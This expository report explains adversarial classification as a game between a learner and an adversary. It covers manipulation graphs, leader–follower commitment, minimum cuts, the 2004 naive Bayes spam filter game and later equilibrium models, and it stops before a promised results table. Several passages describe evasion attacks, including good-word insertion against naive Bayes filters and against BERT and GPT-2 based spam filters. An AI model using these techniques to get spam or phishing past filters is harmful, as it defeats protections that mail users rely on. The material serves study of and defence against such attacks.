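# Adversarial classification as a game: the min-cut approach and what followed from it

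## Classifiers, games and minimum cuts: the basic notions

Adversarial classification, a branch of machine learning, studies programs that sort inputs into classes while somebody changes those inputs to get a particular answer. Spam filtering is the standard example. A filter learns which words are common in junk mail, and spammers who find this out use different words in their next messages. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed to the same pattern in intrusion detection, fraud detection, aerial surveillance and web search, and described it as a game between two players. A group around the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later showed that, under certain conditions, the best possible classifier here is a minimum cut, an object from network theory.

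### Classifiers and the cost of their errors

A classifier is a function that takes a list of an item's features and returns a class. For an email, a simple list has a yes-or-no entry for each word in the vocabulary, recording whether the word occurs. With two classes, the classifier either accepts the item (delivers the message, grants the loan, admits the student) or rejects it. Papers in this field differ on which outcome they call "positive". Dalvi and colleagues use it for malicious messages, while work on loans and admissions uses it for successful applicants. To avoid confusion, this report uses "accepted" for the outcome that the person behind the input wants.

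A classifier errs when it accepts an item that deserves rejection, such as a spam message, or rejects one that deserves acceptance, such as a letter from a friend. D⁺(x) is the probability that the next item has description x and deserves acceptance, and D⁻(x) is the probability that it has description x and deserves rejection. Accepting x therefore contributes D⁻(x) to the classification error, and rejecting x contributes D⁺(x). The classification error is the sum of these contributions over all descriptions. Even the best classifier usually has some error, because a letter from a friend and a spam message can have the same description.

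The two errors are rarely equally harmful. In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave a filter 1 point for each correct decision and took away 1 point for each spam message it delivered. The penalty for rejecting a legitimate message was 10, 100 or 1,000 points. These scores determine how sure a filter should be before it rejects a message. With a 10-point penalty, rejecting a message that is spam with probability p earns p − 10(1 − p) points on average, and accepting it earns (1 − p) − p. Rejection is better only when p exceeds 11/13, or about 85%. The threshold rises to about 98% at a penalty of 100 and about 99.8% at 1,000. A filter should therefore reject a message that is 90% likely to be spam only at the smallest of the three penalties.

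The learner, meaning the player who chooses the classifier, does not normally know these probabilities and estimates them from frequencies in a training set of past items with their correct classes. This works only if future items come from the same distribution as past ones. If nine in ten messages with a certain wording were junk last month, the filter relies on roughly the same proportion next month. Nearly all learning methods assume, as Dalvi and colleagues put it, that the process generating the data is independent of what the learner does. Spammers break that assumption when they insert innocent words or split suspicious ones with punctuation. Methods for drifting data do not solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

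### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the classifier by inserting or altering training examples. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the item that a finished classifier is about to judge. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, makes the same division and shows why the mathematics differs. A poisoner has to work out how a changed dataset would change the learned classifier, which puts one optimisation problem inside another, whereas an evader faces a fixed classifier.

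Adversarial classification in the 2004 game is about evasion. Dalvi and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the training set, and the work on minimum cuts also starts from truthful past examples. Evasion is harder to separate from tampering with training data when the learner keeps learning from the cases it judges. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a learner that judges applicants one at a time and sees only what each applicant chose to present. The data for its next decision therefore already contain manipulation, although nobody set out to corrupt them.

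### The manipulation graph

A manipulation graph shows which changes a sender can make to evade a classifier. It has a point for every possible message and an arrow from x to x′ whenever the sender of x can present x′ instead. Suppose a spam message M reads "cheap pills", M₁ adds the harmless word "meeting", and M₂ adds "agenda" as well. The graph then has arrows from M to M₁, from M₁ to M₂ and from M to M₂. If spammers can add words but not remove them, as in one of the scenarios of Dalvi and colleagues, no arrow runs from M₁ back to M. Each point also has an arrow to itself, because a sender can always leave the message unchanged. According to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), Zhang and Conitzer introduced manipulation graphs in 2021.

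The arrows can also represent withholding information, which need not be fraud. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, consider a college that asks for at least one of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. An applicant with a low SAT score and a high ACT score can leave out the SAT, and the college cannot tell this applicant from one who took only the ACT. There is therefore an arrow from "low, high" to "missing, high", but none in the other direction, because applicants cannot report a score they do not have.

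Withholding is also transitive, meaning that whenever arrows lead from x to x′ and from x′ to x″, an arrow also leads directly from x to x″. Dropping one score and then another is the same as dropping both at once. Transitivity fails for a spammer who can add at most twenty words to a message. An arrow leads from the message to a version with fifteen extra words, and another from that version to one with fifteen more, but no arrow leads directly from the first to the last because they differ by thirty words. Much of the later theory depends on whether the graph is transitive.

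A manipulation graph shows which changes are possible, but not how much money or effort they take or who would want to make them. In spam detection, only spammers have a reason to change their messages because, as Vorobeychik observes, senders of harmless messages gain nothing by making them look like something else. Someone who changes inputs so that the classifier makes mistakes is usually called an adversary. In college admissions, by contrast, any applicant facing rejection will make a change that gets them admitted if the graph allows one, whether or not they deserve admission. Such a person is called an agent, and research on agents is called strategic classification.

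Hutton and colleagues specify that an agent whose true description is x stays at x if the classifier accepts x or accepts nothing that x can reach. Otherwise the agent moves to a reachable description that the classifier accepts, using a fixed rule to choose if there are several. Suppose a filter rejects M and M₁ but accepts M₂. The sender of M then presents M₂ and is accepted. This is an error if the sender deserved rejection, but it prevents one if the sender deserved acceptance, as a good applicant who had one bad test day might. Such manipulation therefore hurts the learner only when the agent should be rejected.

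### Best responses, equilibria and commitment

The agent's rule is a best response, the move that serves a player best given what the other player does. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a small game to show how much the order of moves matters. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Right |
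|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does (1 rather than 0, or 3 rather than 2). The column player can foresee this, and the best response to Up is Left. Up and Left give each player 1 and form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

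If the row player instead commits to a choice first and the other player sees it, the game becomes a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game. If the leader plays Up, the follower still plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader plays Down, the follower's best response is Right, and the leader gets 2. Commitment doubles the leader's payoff, but only if it is binding. A leader who merely announced Down would gain by switching to Up at the last moment, and a follower who knew this would ignore the announcement.

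Up and Down are pure strategies, meaning single actions. A randomised, or mixed, strategy assigns a probability to each. Suppose the leader commits to playing Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, and the follower knows these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The follower then plays Right, which gives 0.51 on average, rather than Left, which gives 0.49. The leader earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. As the probabilities approach one half, this average approaches 2.5.

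The gain disappears if the follower sees the result of the draw before moving, because the leader then gets 1 after Up and 2 after Down. But secrecy does not always favour the leader. Hutton and colleagues describe a sequence of agents who face classifiers that a learner draws at random. If the agents see only the probabilities, the number of mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best fixed classifier can grow in proportion to the number of agents, whereas slower growth is possible if the learner reveals each drawn classifier.

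In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. If a spammer has two disguises and a filter can check for only one of them, a filter that always checks for the same disguise catches nothing, because the spammer uses the other. A filter that checks for each with probability one half catches half the messages on average, whatever the spammer does, and a spammer who chooses between the disguises with equal probability can limit any filter to half. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. The highest expected payoff that one player can guarantee by randomising equals the lowest to which the other can limit it by randomising. As Conitzer explains, it follows that committing to a randomised strategy brings no advantage in such games, since the leader's best commitment is the same as the Nash equilibrium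 strategy.

Spam filtering with unequal penalties for errors is not zero-sum, because blocking a legitimate email may lose the filter 1,000 points and gain the spammer nothing. The game is also far too large for a payoff table, because each pure strategy for the learner is a whole classifier, with a decision for every possible input. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ classifiers, a number with 309 digits. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that computing equilibria would in general be intractable. Graph cuts, where they apply, avoid the need for a payoff table.

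### Flows and cuts

A directed graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge runs one way between two nodes. Each edge has a capacity, the most it can carry. One node is the source s and another is the sink t. A flow assigns each edge an amount between zero and its capacity, so that the amount entering each node other than s and t equals the amount leaving it. A cut divides the nodes into a source side, which contains s, and a sink side, which contains t. The capacity of the cut is the total capacity of the edges from the source side to the sink side, and edges in the other direction do not count.

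Both ideas had an early military use. In the mid-1950s Theodore Harris, a US Air Force researcher, and Frank Ross, a retired general, modelled the railways between the Soviet Union and its satellites as 44 regions and 105 links. They wanted to know how much material the trains could move, and which links could be destroyed with the least effort to stop it. Erickson's textbook chapter *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts* describes this work and proves the theorem that connects the two questions.

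A graph with four nodes, s, a, b and t, illustrates this. Its edges have capacities 5 (s to a), 2 (s to b), 1 (a to b), 1 (a to t) and 4 (b to t). One possible flow sends 1 unit through a alone, 1 unit through a and then b, and 2 units through b alone, for a total of 4. The graph has four possible cuts, and the last column of the table gives their capacities when the edge from a to b has unlimited capacity.

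| Source side | Edges severed | Capacity | Capacity with a→b unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | s→a, s→b | 5 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| s, a | s→b, a→b, a→t | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | infinite |
| s, b | s→a, b→t | 5 + 4 = 9 | 9 |
| s, a, b | a→t, b→t | 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 |

No flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because everything that travels from s to t has to cross from one side of the cut to the other. A flow of 4 and a cut of 4 must therefore be the maximum flow and the minimum cut. The maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut in every such graph. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved this theorem in 1954, and Peter Elias, Amiel Feinstein and Claude Shannon found it independently in 1956.

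Ford and Fulkerson's proof also gives an algorithm. It starts with any flow and searches for a route from s to t that can carry more. Each step of the route goes either forward along an edge with spare capacity or backward along an edge whose flow can be reduced. The algorithm sends more flow along the route and repeats the search until no such route remains. At that point, consider the set of nodes that such steps can still reach from s. Every edge leading out of this set is full and every edge leading into it is empty, so the flow equals the capacity of the cut around the set. In the example, the edge from s to a still has 3 units of spare capacity when the flow reaches 4, so a can be reached from s. Every edge from s or a to the remaining nodes is full, so the set contains only s and a, which gives the cut with the smallest capacity in the table.

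If the capacities are whole numbers, each round adds at least one unit of flow, so the method must eventually stop. An unlucky choice of routes can still make it slow. In a graph of the same shape with capacity X on the four outer edges and 1 on the middle edge, it may take 2X rounds when two would be enough. More careful rules for choosing routes remove this problem.

The last column of the table shows the effect of giving the edge from a to b infinite capacity. The cut that previously had the smallest capacity now has infinite capacity, so the minimum moves to the cut with capacity 5, and the maximum flow rises to 5. As long as some cut has finite capacity, a minimum cut never severs an edge with infinite capacity. Setting a capacity to infinity therefore forbids cutting that edge within an otherwise ordinary minimum-cut calculation. In a program, any number larger than the sum of the other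 capacities, here 12, has the same effect.

The prohibition only forbids a on the source side with b on the sink side; the reverse arrangement still has its old capacity of 9. A manipulation graph requires this asymmetry. If the source side stands for "rejected", the sink side stands for "accepted", and each arrow from x to x′ has infinite capacity, then no minimum cut can reject x while accepting x′. That is the only combination in which the sender of x would gain by presenting x′. A cut can still accept x and reject x′, which is harmless because no sender would leave an accepted position for a rejected one. Krishnaswamy and colleagues build their MINCUT classifier from edges of this kind.

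## The 2004 game between a spam filter and a spammer

*Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 survey of adversarial machine learning, traces the field back to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues. Dalvi and colleagues defined payoffs for a spam filter and a spammer, then worked out the spammer's best disguise against an ordinary filter and the filter's best reply to it. They also stated a theorem about equilibrium, but their method does not use it.

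### Moves and payoffs

Each item has a description x, made up of n features, and a true class y, which is malicious or innocent. The adversary chooses a rule A that turns each malicious item x into A(x), and the rule may leave some of these items as they are. Innocent items never move, so A(x) = x for all of them. The learner chooses a classifier C, which has to judge A(x) without access to x. Each player tries to maximise an expected payoff:

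- Learner: Σ P(x, y) · [u(C(A(x)), y) − m(x)]
- Adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [v(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Here P(x, y) is the probability of description x and class y before any manipulation. The learner's score u depends on its decision and the true class, and m(x) is the cost of measuring the features that the classifier uses. The adversary's score v is positive when the learner accepts a malicious item, negative when the learner rejects one, and zero for innocent items, whatever the learner decides. In the spam experiments, v is 20 for a delivered spam message and 0 for a blocked one.

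The adversary's cost of changing x to x′, written W(x, x′), is the sum of the costs of changing the individual features. This cost can include lost sales as well as effort, since a spammer who rewrites an advertisement until it no longer sells anything gains nothing by getting it delivered.

The spam experiments don't test the part of the model that deals with measurement costs, because these hardly matter when a computer can read words with very little computation. They do matter in counter-terrorism, where collecting information can require many staff and intrude on people's privacy.

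### The cheapest disguise

The filter in the 2004 game uses naive Bayes, then the standard method for filtering spam. Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. It starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word in the vocabulary. If the message contains the word, the ratio is the share of spam that contains it divided by the share of legitimate mail that does. If the message lacks the word, the ratio is the share of spam that lacks it divided by the share of legitimate mail that does.

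| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.222 |
| meeting | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| agenda | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.125 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1. A message containing only "pills" then has odds of 8 × 1.8 × 1.125 = 16.2 of being spam. At the 10-point penalty, the rejection threshold of 11/13 corresponds to odds of 5.5, so the filter rejects the message.

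Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each word contributes a fixed amount to the total. The message has log odds of 2.785 and the threshold is 1.705. Dalvi and colleagues call the difference, here 1.080, the gap. The spammer must lower the log odds by at least this much to get the message delivered. Adding "agenda" replaces the factor 1.125 with 0.5 and lowers the log odds by 0.811, which is too little. Adding "meeting" replaces 1.8 with 0.2 and lowers them by 2.197, which is enough. If each added word carries a penalty of 1, the disguise with the lowest penalty is to add "meeting" alone.

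With a real vocabulary, the spammer has many possible combinations of changes. Dalvi and colleagues write the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each possible change of a feature i to a new value has a variable δ, which is 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 otherwise. Each change also has a cost W and a gain g, the amount by which it lowers the log odds. The spammer minimises Σ W·δ subject to Σ g·δ ≥ gap, with at most one new value for each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of the message.

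The spammer's problem is a form of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in polynomial time. Starting with the change that has the highest gain per unit of cost does not always give the lowest total cost. Suppose the gap is 10 units and three words have gains of 9, 5 and 5 and costs of 5, 3 and 3. The word with a gain of 9 has the highest gain per unit of cost, but the spammer would need a second word to close the gap, for a total cost of 8. The two words with gains of 5 close it at a total cost of 6.

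Dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers, avoids checking every combination. It requires the gains to be whole numbers, so the spammer first rounds them to a chosen unit. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by at least w units with the first i words. The spammer either skips word i or uses it, so

F(i, w) = min { F(i − 1, w), cᵢ + F(i − 1, w − gᵢ) },

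where cᵢ and gᵢ are the cost and gain of word i. The cost is 0 once w is zero or less, and infinite if no words remain while w is still positive. In the example, skipping the last word gives F(2, 10) = 8 and using it gives 3 + F(2, 5) = 3 + 3 = 6. The running time grows with the size of the gap in these units multiplied by the total number of values that the features can take. A smaller unit makes the answer more accurate and the calculation slower.

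The spammer then sends the disguised message only if the disguise takes fewer points than a delivery earns. If a delivery earns 20 points and each word of the disguise takes 1, the limit is about 20 words. The spammer can also give up on some messages without running the program. For example, if no change lowers the log odds by more than 0.5 per point used, 20 points cannot close a gap larger than 10.

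### The filter's best reply

A learner who knows this rule can work out which messages spammers will actually send. The frequency of each description in legitimate mail stays the same, as does the overall share of spam. Only the distribution of descriptions within spam changes:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged, either because the ordinary filter already accepts it or because every disguise costs too much. The adversary-aware filter replaces the original probability with P_A and makes the decision with the higher expected score. In the three-word example, spammers add "meeting" to each message that the ordinary filter would reject. The table shows what happens to the four possible messages that contain "pills".

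| Message | Share of spam before disguise | Share of spam after disguise | Share of legitimate mail | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 64.8% | 0% | 4% | 16.2 | 0 |
| pills, agenda | 7.2% | 0% | 1% | 7.2 | 0 |
| pills, meeting | 7.2% | 72% | 4% | 1.8 | 18 |
| pills, meeting, agenda | 0.8% | 8% | 1% | 0.8 | 8 |

The ordinary filter rejects the first two messages and the aware filter rejects the last two. Once the spammer disguises messages, the ordinary filter misses all the spam, while the aware filter misses only the 20% that never mentioned pills. Both reject 5% of legitimate mail. The aware filter accepts a message that contains only "pills" because a spammer who follows the rule would never send one.

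Dalvi and colleagues derive the two strategies from five assumptions:

1. Each player knows all the other's payoffs and costs, and both know the naive Bayes model that the learner trained.
2. The adversary believes that the learner is unaware of any manipulation and uses this ordinary model.
3. The learner believes that the adversary applies the cheapest-camouflage rule to every malicious item.
4. Nobody has tampered with the training data.
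5. Every real change has a positive cost, and a direct change never costs more than the same change made in two steps.

The last assumption makes the sum for P_A manageable. In principle, the learner would have to check every possible spam message to see whether its lowest-cost disguise is x′. But if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of x, undoing any single change must bring the message back over the threshold, since otherwise the spammer would have skipped that change. x′ must also be the lowest-cost disguise of every message partway between x and x′. If a partway message had a lower-cost disguise, the spammer could have reached that disguise from x at lower cost too.

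The learner can therefore start with x′, undo one change at a time, and keep only the changes that lead back to a message whose cheapest disguise is x′. Every other message that could have turned into x′ differs from it by some combination of these changes. Undoing the changes singly gives a lower bound on the amount of disguised spam at x′, and undoing them in every combination gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is high enough, the learner rejects the message without calculating the exact amount. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound alone worked well in practice.

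### Results on real email

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. For cross-validation, Dalvi and colleagues divided it into ten parts and tested a filter on each part after training it on the other nine. In three separate scenarios, the spammer could disguise messages by adding words at 1 point each, adding characters at 0.1 points each (which allowed about 200 characters), or replacing words with synonyms from the WordNet database at 1 point each. The table gives the number of spam messages delivered, then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

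| Spammer's changes | Filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Added words | Ordinary | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Added words | Aware | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Added characters | Ordinary | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Added characters | Aware | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Synonyms | Ordinary | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
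| Synonyms | Aware | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

At the 10-point penalty, adding words got all 481 spam messages past the ordinary filter, which had missed only 94 before. The aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Substituting synonyms got fewer messages past the ordinary filter than adding words did, probably because most words have few synonyms, but it got more past the aware filter, which missed 164.

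The aware filter did slightly better against disguised spam than the ordinary filter did against undisguised spam. Dalvi and colleagues explain that spammers rarely send a message unaltered, so the aware filter can safely accept some legitimate messages that look like undisguised spam. At the 1,000-point penalty, the counts in the table give the ordinary filter an average score of 0.54 per message on undisguised mail and the aware filter 0.89 against spam disguised with added words. Nearly all of that difference comes from a single legitimate message that the ordinary filter blocked.

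On a second collection, with 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs, the disguises pushed the ordinary filter's average score below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam. It did almost as well on this collection when Dalvi and colleagues trained it on Ling-Spam, which suggests that it can tolerate some ordinary change in the mail it receives.

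In all these tests, however, the simulated spammers followed exactly the rule the learner had prepared for. They also knew the filter's word weights, as the first assumption requires, but real spammers have to guess them. In 2004, John Graham-Cumming tested the spam filter POPFile with messages to which random words had been added. Only 0.04% of them got through, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006).

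Spammers can get more spam past a filter by choosing the words they add to their messages more carefully. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, a related model that also adds up word weights, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made spam look more suspicious, because much spam already contained them. A spammer who compared public collections of spam and ordinary English could choose words that were typical of ordinary English and rare in spam. With the best collection for each filter, adding 150 or fewer of these words got half of the blocked spam through. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 30 words to do the same.

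The adversary of Dalvi and colleagues got all its spam past the filter with about 20 words, but the Ling-Spam collection may have made this easier. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, which describes the collection, presents its experiments most directly as a study of filters for mailing lists and newsgroups. On a linguistics list, a few words such as "phonetic" and "grammar" are strong evidence that a message is legitimate.

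Added words have since been tried on neural language models. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained filters based on BERT and GPT-2 on Ling-Spam and inserted 23 words selected by attacking a simpler classifier. Both filters missed all the spam when these words were at the start of each message. With the words at the end, the fully trained filters missed 4% and 10%, compared with 2% and 3% without an attack. Tang and Li attribute the difference to the way such models use early context. But they also cut each message to its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). Twenty-three unusual words at the start would have filled most or all of that space, so little of the actual spam probably reached the filters.

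A fall in accuracy can also greatly overstate evasion. Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, compared a word-frequency filter with DistilBERT, a small neural language model. Both had more than 98% accuracy on ordinary test mail and about 64% on a set of 275 manipulated emails. Most of the errors on the manipulated set were rejections of legitimate emails. The word-frequency filter rejected 78 of the 112 legitimate emails, and DistilBERT rejected 85. The share of phishing that got through rose from about 1% to 13% for the word-frequency filter and 9% for DistilBERT. Only this missed phishing counts as evasion in the 2004 game.

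Filters that people use are still open to such attacks. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent ordinary and altered spam to messaging apps and online filtering services, and also tested published models. Every system missed more than 5% of the ordinary spam, and altered messages could fool all of them. They then trained their own filters on altered spam, which protected the filters almost fully against new alterations of a similar kind, but much less against a different kind, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters. The aware filter of 2004 has the same weakness, because the learner has to know in advance how spammers will disguise their messages.

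### What happens when both keep adapting

In the three-word example, a spammer who learns about the aware filter could get 72% of spam delivered as "pills" or "pills, agenda" simply by leaving out "meeting". Li and Vorobeychik (2018) observe in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* that Dalvi and colleagues modeled only the first two steps of a sequence of best responses, and that their adversary does not respond optimally to the improved filter.

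Dalvi and colleagues simulated further rounds in a simplified form. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and designed disguises against this copy. The learner then calculated the best reply to those disguises. The copy performed about as well as the filter it imitated, so the spammer was not adapting to an unrealistically weak filter.

In the simulation with added words, the players never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's average score alternated between two values. Suppose "meeting" is typical of legitimate mail at the start. Spammers add it to their messages, the aware filter catches many of these, and the next model learns that "meeting" is common in spam. Spammers then switch to other words, such as "seminar". "Meeting" now occurs mainly in legitimate mail again, so the model after that treats it as a sign of legitimate mail,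 and spammers go back to it. The aware filter still scored better than the ordinary one in every round, especially at the 1,000-point penalty.

Both players in the simulation keep to the same list of features, but real spammers don't have to. Dalvi and colleagues expected people to remain involved for this reason, and proposed letting them add new features to the filter in each round. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, where filters that read only an email's text could not find it. Developers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise.

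### The equilibrium theorem

Theorem 2.1 of the 2004 paper covers a game in which, for any two descriptions x and x′, the adversary either can change x to x′ at a cost of 1 or cannot make the change. According to the theorem, this game always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of instances. Dalvi and colleagues omitted the proof "due to lack of space" and did not say whether the equilibrium uses pure or mixed strategies.

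The equilibrium must sometimes be mixed, because in some games no pair of pure strategies is stable. Suppose half of all mail is a spam message M, which the spammer can turn into either x₁ or x₂. Legitimate copies of x₁ and x₂ each make up a quarter of all mail. Both kinds of error are equally bad for the learner, and a delivery is worth more than 1 to the spammer. If the spammer always chooses x₁, the learner does best to reject x₁ and accept x₂, and the spammer then gains by switching to x₂. The reverse happens if the spammer always chooses x₂. If the spammer leaves M unchanged, the learner rejects M and accepts the other two, so the spammer gains by using either disguise.

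John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so for mixed strategies, only the speed of the algorithm in Theorem 2.1 is new. That speed is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that checks for only 30 words has more than a billion possible inputs.

Dalvi and colleagues gave several reasons for not building their method on equilibrium. Calculating an equilibrium requires the exact probability of every instance, which neither player knows in practice. Without the all-or-nothing condition, the best algorithms they knew for games that are not zero-sum could also take time exponential in the number of classifiers, and that number grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. A correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends a move to each player, is easier to compute but would still take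 doubly exponential time.

They also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes the opponent plays optimally too, which they considered "highly unrealistic" for spammers. Standard game theory offers no guidance when that assumption fails, and faster algorithms would not fix this. They therefore left the general existence and form of equilibria open.

The number of classifiers has since proved manageable in some related games. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) found that the learner in their model needs to randomise only among simple threshold rules, and that there are at most one more of these than there are possible inputs. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) obtained a similar reduction for a learner who does not know the attacker's objective. However, the 2016 model does not fit a filter that blocks spam before anyone reads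 it, because attackers in the model keep their reward even when they are detected. For one game with all-or-nothing changes, Krishnaswamy and colleagues later used a minimum cut to find the best classifier, a tool that Dalvi and colleagues do not mention.

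## Who moves first, what each side knows and what each wants

In the 2004 game, the learner moves last, both players know each other's payoffs, and the spammer weighs the benefit of getting each message delivered against the cost of disguising it. Later models change these assumptions, which also changes which classifier is best.

### The order of moves

*Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton, 2010) describes a lender who can demand proof when applicants say they own a home. Suppose demanding proof costs the lender 1 per application. If the lender trusts a false claim, the lender loses 6 and the applicant gains 4. An applicant caught lying loses 4. The table shows the payoffs when the applicant does not own a home, with the lender's listed first.

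| | Truthful | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Trust | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |

If the lender and the applicant choose at the same time, no pair of single actions is stable. If the lender verifies, the applicant tells the truth, but then the lender does better by not verifying, and the applicant goes back to lying. In the only Nash equilibrium, the lender verifies with probability 1/2, the applicant lies with probability 1/6, and the lender's average payoff is −1.

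Now suppose the lender moves first and commits to verifying 51% of applications. A false claim earns 0.49 × 4 − 0.51 × 4 = −0.08 on average, so applicants tell the truth and the lender pays only 0.51. As in Conitzer's game, this works only if the commitment is binding.

The adversary can also move first. An adversary who controls many applications might put false claims in 16% of them. A lender who knows this share loses 0.96 per application on average by trusting them and 1 by verifying them, so the lender trusts them. The adversary earns 0.64 per application, compared with nothing under the other two orders of play.

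The lender's advantage from leading depends on the payoffs too. If the lender collects the liar's penalty of 4, and a trusted lie costs the lender the 4 that the applicant gains, the lender's payoffs in the right-hand column become 3 and −4. The Nash equilibrium then gives the lender −0.5, and no commitment does better. Leading also gives the learner no advantage whenever its payoff is the adversary's loss minus an amount that depends only on the classifier. The adversary's best response to any classifier is then also the response that hurts the learner most, as in a zero-sum game.

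Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues let the adversary move first because developers usually retune a classifier after they see a change in the data. In their main example, malware sends spam from infected computers, and a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails. The malware's author chooses a sending rate, and the learner then chooses the threshold with the lowest misclassification cost. An author who looks ahead picks a rate so close to normal use that a lower threshold would flag too many ordinary computers. The error at this equilibrium indicates how the detector will perform in the long run and can also show which features are worth using. In the simulations, a feature that worked well at first could become ineffective once the adversary adapted.

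Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study players who move at the same time. They consider it too pessimistic to assume that spammers see the filter first, since email providers do not publish full details of their defences. In their game, the learner chooses a list of weights w and rejects a message x when its score w·x is positive. The adversary, who stands for all senders together, changes each training message xᵢ to ẋᵢ. Each player minimises a cost:

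- Learner: Σ cᵢ ℓ(w·ẋᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_L/2) ‖w‖²
- Adversary: Σ dᵢ ℓ(w·ẋᵢ, −1) + (ρ_A/2n) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and n is the number of messages. The logistic loss ℓ(z, y) = log(1 + e^(−yz)) is small when the score z has the same sign as y and is far from zero. The adversary therefore wants a negative score for every message. The constant ρ_L sets the penalty on large weights, and ρ_A sets the penalty on changes to messages. The numbers cᵢ and dᵢ express how much message i matters to each player, and each set adds up to 1. The players' interests conflict over spam, but both want the filter to accept legitimate mail.

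This game always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, because each player chooses from a bounded convex set and minimizes a smooth, strongly convex (bowl-shaped) function of its own choice. There is only one equilibrium if ρ_L·ρ_A is at least n Σ cᵢdᵢ. When all messages matter equally, this condition becomes ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_A. The more easily senders can change their messages, the more strongly the learner has to restrain the weights to meet it. For other loss functions, the proof also requires both players' losses to have the same curvature.

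A unique equilibrium matters because players who aim for different equilibria can both end up with arbitrarily high costs. Brückner and Scheffer published conditions for uniqueness in 2009, but Kanzow found an error in the proof. The proof wrote a matrix as the sum of two others, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which does not follow. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) each have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2.

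In tests, two different algorithms always reached the same equilibrium from random starting points when the new condition held. They still did when ρ_L was as low as a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

Brückner and colleagues trained spam filters on 400 of the oldest emails in each of four collections. The table compares ordinary logistic regression with its equilibrium version, on unchanged mail and on mail that the adversary had changed according to the equilibrium strategy. The figures are F-measures, which combine the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of the emails it rejects that are spam, and a perfect filter scores 1.

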